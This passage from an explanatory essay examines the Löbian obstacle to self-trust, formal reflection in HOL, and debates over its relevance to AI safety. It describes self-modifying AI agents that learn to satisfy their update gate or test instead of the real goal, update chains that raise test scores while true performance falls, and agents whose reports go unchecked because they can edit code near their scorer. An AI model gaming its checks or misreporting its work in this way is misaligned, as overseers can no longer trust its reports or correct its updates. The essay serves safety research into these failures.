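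Fallenstein and Kumar had proposed another application, a version of HOL that users could extend from within. Milawa accepts a new proof checker only if the old one could have proved everything the new one accepts. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested requiring only that everything the new checker accepts be true.

The two requirements differ for a checker that accepts, as an extra axiom, the formal statement that HOL is consistent. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove this statement, so a checker with that axiom would fail Milawa's test. But the statement is true in every model of inner HOL if µ contains an infinite set, so the checker could pass the test that Fallenstein and Kumar proposed. They wanted to compare the two approaches in practice, but no such comparison seems to have appeared. Candle's computation rule is a related case, since its developers proved the rule sound before adding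 it to the checker, but they did the proof in HOL4, not in Candle itself.

As of 2026, nobody outside the original project appears to have published a completed proof that uses the reflection automation. The clearest sign of outside interest is emberian's *svenvs*, a personal GitHub project describing a self-modifying system built on HOL4 and Candle. By the author's account, its one remaining unproved assumption about self-trust is that a sound kernel can certify a logically stronger successor. The author intends to derive this from the LCA part of hol-reflection but has not yet done so, and attributes the delay to limits of processor time and memory, "not a logic gap". The README gives no measurements to support this explanation, though it would fit the scaling problem that Kumar and Fallenstein met in 2017.

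## Does the result bear on the safety of AI systems?

Fallenstein and Kumar wrote for people who build theorem provers, and they barely mention AI. The case for relevance to AI safety comes from elsewhere. In the summary of their $36,750 grant, they start from the idea that AI systems doing AI research on themselves are one route to machines much smarter than people. They thought a highly reliable agent would probably use formal deduction where it fits, for example to reason about programs, including later versions of itself. An agent that does so runs into the Löbian obstacle.

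Soares made a more modest case. He thought practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI worked with logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". Any capable reasoner has to judge such claims without running every program to completion. He hoped the HOL project would test the theory, and that a working example would show program verification researchers that useful reflection is possible. The implementation exposed problems that were not apparent from the theory, but there is little sign that it influenced other researchers.

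In comments that Soares published with his replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, said he expected any technique that ends up in a safe AI to have a very simple core, and the complicated parts of today's solutions not to carry over. By that standard, this work's idea of proving a claim for an unknown number of levels could last, but the model construction that makes the idea work in HOL would not.

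### Will future systems reason by proof at all?

Open Philanthropy asked two of its technical advisers to judge how much the paper mattered for AI safety, and published both reviews anonymously. One reviewer thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but "less promising than usual" as safety research. They expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it helps but do not work by proving theorems, and thought some AI systems might be tools that do not act on their own. They thought AI based on theorem proving would probably arrive much later, if at all, which made the problem less urgent, and that a finite tower of reflection axioms might be enough to deal with it.

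Soares replied that a heuristic that approximates something that wouldn't work probably won't work too well either. He added that diagonalization isn't specific to systems based on logic. Diagonalization, the trick behind Gödel's theorem, involves building an object that refers to the method meant to judge it and does the opposite of what the method predicts. He also thought the difference between agents and tools had little bearing on the question, but he put off explaining why.

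A recent theorem supports him on diagonalization. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define a *gate* as a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update to an AI agent. For any gate, they construct an update that first runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts and well if it rejects. No gate can therefore accept exactly the real improvements. A gate that tosses coins and gives the right answer at least two times in three on every update cannot exist either, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict.

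The theorem concerns gates that must judge every possible update correctly, so it is still far from showing that heuristic gates fail in practice. A gate that never accepts a bad update is easy to build if it may also reject good ones. The replacement mechanism in the operating-system example is such a gate, since it rejects any update that arrives without a proof, even a safe one. The Löbian obstacle arises later, when a system with such a gate has to prove that its successor's equally strict gate can be trusted.

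Approximations to impossible ideals can also be useful. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but tools can prove termination for many of the programs people write. Soares's reply succeeds only if heuristic reasoners approximate proof-based self-trust in particular and inherit its failure, and he argued for neither. The reviewer did not say how a heuristic reasoner would decide whether to trust its successor, only that it would not do so by proving theorems.

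### Trust without proof

The other internal reviewer was also sceptical, but thought that anyone who found the question clear-cut had probably not engaged with the argument in favour. The reviewer doubted that reflection would be a problem for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use, and endorsed an argument by Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers.

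Christiano set out the argument on the website Arbital, in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Suppose an agent A, which shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do, is considering whether to build an agent B. A can estimate how good the world will be if B exists, as it would any other quantity, and its estimate will not be predictably too high or too low. So A gives B's existence the right weight without a special theory of self-trust. Christiano concluded that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that otherwise they can hand it to an AI that reasons at that level.

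Christiano also considered the objection that a long series of changes demands more confidence than ordinary judgement can give. If each change has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, ten changes will all succeed about 90% of the time, but a thousand almost never will. Christiano thought the number would be nearer ten, because ten successive improvements of 30% make a system more than 13 times as productive, by which point the original design is obsolete. He also thought that the dangerous kind of error was rare, because it has to change what a program aims at while leaving it working almost exactly as intended. Earlier versions could monitor their successors and catch many of the remaining errors.

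He also did not think that people have an axiom of self-trust. They trust themselves as far as experience supports it. A reasoner that learns its own opinion on a question can treat that opinion as evidence, which other evidence may outweigh.

The weak point is the assumption that A shares our values and makes unbiased estimates. Once that is granted, little remains to prove, and the hard question is whether anyone can build such an A and check that they have done so. An agent may make good estimates in familiar cases but bad ones about a successor unlike anything it has met. Christiano also assumed that AI design generally involves no adversary looking for rare failures. Moser and colleagues construct an update that is such an adversary, and they argue that a system which can predict its gate may learn to satisfy the gate instead of the real goal. Using probabilities does not solve the problem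 by itself either, since the probabilistic system that Christiano and others designed to avoid the obstacle fell into the procrastination paradox. Christiano acknowledged that it was still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy.

A commenter discussing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* took the other side but conceded much of this. The commenter agreed that whoever builds a safe AI may well resolve the Löb problem as a by-product of other work, but argued that it is rare and valuable to be able to state a difficulty precisely, and that "everything has to start somewhere".

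Soares agreed with most of the reviewer's doubts about probabilistic reasoners. He noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time, so some workable form of self-trust must exist. He saw it as MIRI's job to turn that intuition into a theory, and he pointed to logical induction.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat each mathematical claim as a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true, and the reasoner's probabilities as share prices. They require that no trader with an efficient strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits at those prices. As a result, the reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, if it supposes that its later self will give a claim a probability above 90%, it gives the claim about 90% or more now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017),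 a shorter account, explains that the reasoner has access to its later probabilities only to limited precision. With exact access, it could not follow this rule for a sentence such as "my later self will give this sentence less than 90%", which is false whenever the later self is confident of it. This probabilistic self-trust does not need the implication from "provable" to "true", which Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving for every claim.

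Kumar suggested to Creighton that logical induction could solve the problem of self-reference. This is plausible if the aim is a theory of belief, but logical induction has serious gaps as a basis for approving a particular successor. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner whose beliefs were all ruined on the 23rd day would still count as a logical inductor. They describe their algorithm as impractical and note that it does not make decisions. Their results on trust also concern a reasoner's own later beliefs, whereas a system that replaces itself has to judge a program with a different design.

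### The forecasts of 2016 and the practice of 2026

The reviewer who cited Christiano thought that people would most likely never prove strong claims about AI systems, and would instead train systems to reason well and learn from experience how reliable they were. The reviewer also thought it possible that people would prove that an AI will never do something "obviously dumb" while still leaving it a rich range of actions, in which case work like this would probably be very relevant. Overall, the reviewer judged the work "fairly typical" for AI safety research. Its assumptions were somewhat less plausible than those behind some other projects, but the case for its relevance, given those assumptions, was much stronger.

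Soares did not dispute the forecast about training. He thought he and the reviewers disagreed about how hard it is to align a very capable system with human interests when nobody has a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about how far basic research can change which kind of powerful AI comes first. Before the reviews, he gave a 55% chance that the internal reviewers would rate this paper "bad" for its importance to AI risk, and a 15% chance that they would rate it "good".

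Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed strongly that MIRI's research on the foundations of agency was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have closed much of its funding gap. It found the research technically unimpressive but singled out Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as an exception.

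Ten years later, AI development looks much as the reviewers expected. In October 2026 Moser and colleagues described a pattern common to many AI agents, in which the agent proposes changes to its own code, prompts, tools or trained parameters, and a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer accepts or rejects each change. These agents do not have to prove anything about their successors' proofs, so they do not meet the Löbian obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a July paper on self-improvement, names the obstacle and replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period.

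So far, basic research like MIRI's has not changed which sort of AI came first. Whether the lack of a principled understanding is dangerous remains open, and the new practice has weaknesses that proof would not have. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a bounded test while the true score falls, so checking each version against the one before it does not prevent a slow decline. The chain is artificial, though, and does not show how often real tests mislead in this way.

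Neither reviewer discussed the possibility that trained networks might write formal proofs themselves. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a September survey, an automated pipeline now uses Löb's theorem to write proofs, in the theorem prover Lean, that certain pairs of programs will cooperate with each other. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code to prove more theorems. Because the agents can edit code close to the part that scores them, the designers trust none of their reports and recheck every proof with a program the agents may not change.

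That arrangement resembles the simple rule in the operating-system example, under which the replacement mechanism always stays the same. It also makes the plan for a Botworld agent seem more achievable, because language models can now do part of the work of its untrusted suggester. The models do not supply the statement to prove, however. People can state exactly what it means for a program to leave a file alone, but it is far harder to define safe behaviour for a trained network that talks to people and uses tools. Machine-written proofs therefore help most with the ordinary software around a network, such as the checker, the permissions and the update mechanism.

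### Modifications that carry proofs

Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, builds on this division of labour. In her invited paper for a 2026 conference on logic in computer science, she distinguishes the system that changes, the proposer of a change, and a gate that checks the evidence for it. The proposer may be a language model and does not need to be trusted. The gate should be small and mechanical.

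Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level runs the one below, and a program at the bottom can change how the level above it applies functions. Amin uses this to make a number in the position of a function multiply its arguments, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepts a change only with a proof, checked by Lean, that the new interpreter is a *conservative extension* of the old one, which here means that programs that worked before still give the same results. The gate would reject a change that doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

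The Löbian obstacle does not arise in this example because the system never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that someone will have proved it. Lean checks a proof that already exists, and the people who trust Lean conclude from this that the change is harmless. Milawa also leaves that step to its users.

The gates in the tower can change too, since each follows a policy stored one level up, which a program can alter only through the next gate. To preserve the overall guarantee, a new policy must admit only conservative extensions. As long as Lean itself stays fixed, it is enough to prove that any change meeting the new policy's condition is conservative, and trust in Lean again comes from outside. The obstacle returns if the system has to replace Lean's kernel with one that accepts more, or prove from within that everything its future gates admit will be good. Amin's proposal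 avoids the problem by keeping the checker outside the part that changes. She does not mention Löb's theorem, but she lists the proof theory of iterated reflection among the open questions and cites Feferman's work on it. Model polymorphism addresses that question for HOL. Carrying it over to Lean would require a formal model of Lean's type theory inside Lean, and an assumption about universes beyond those the modelled version can use.
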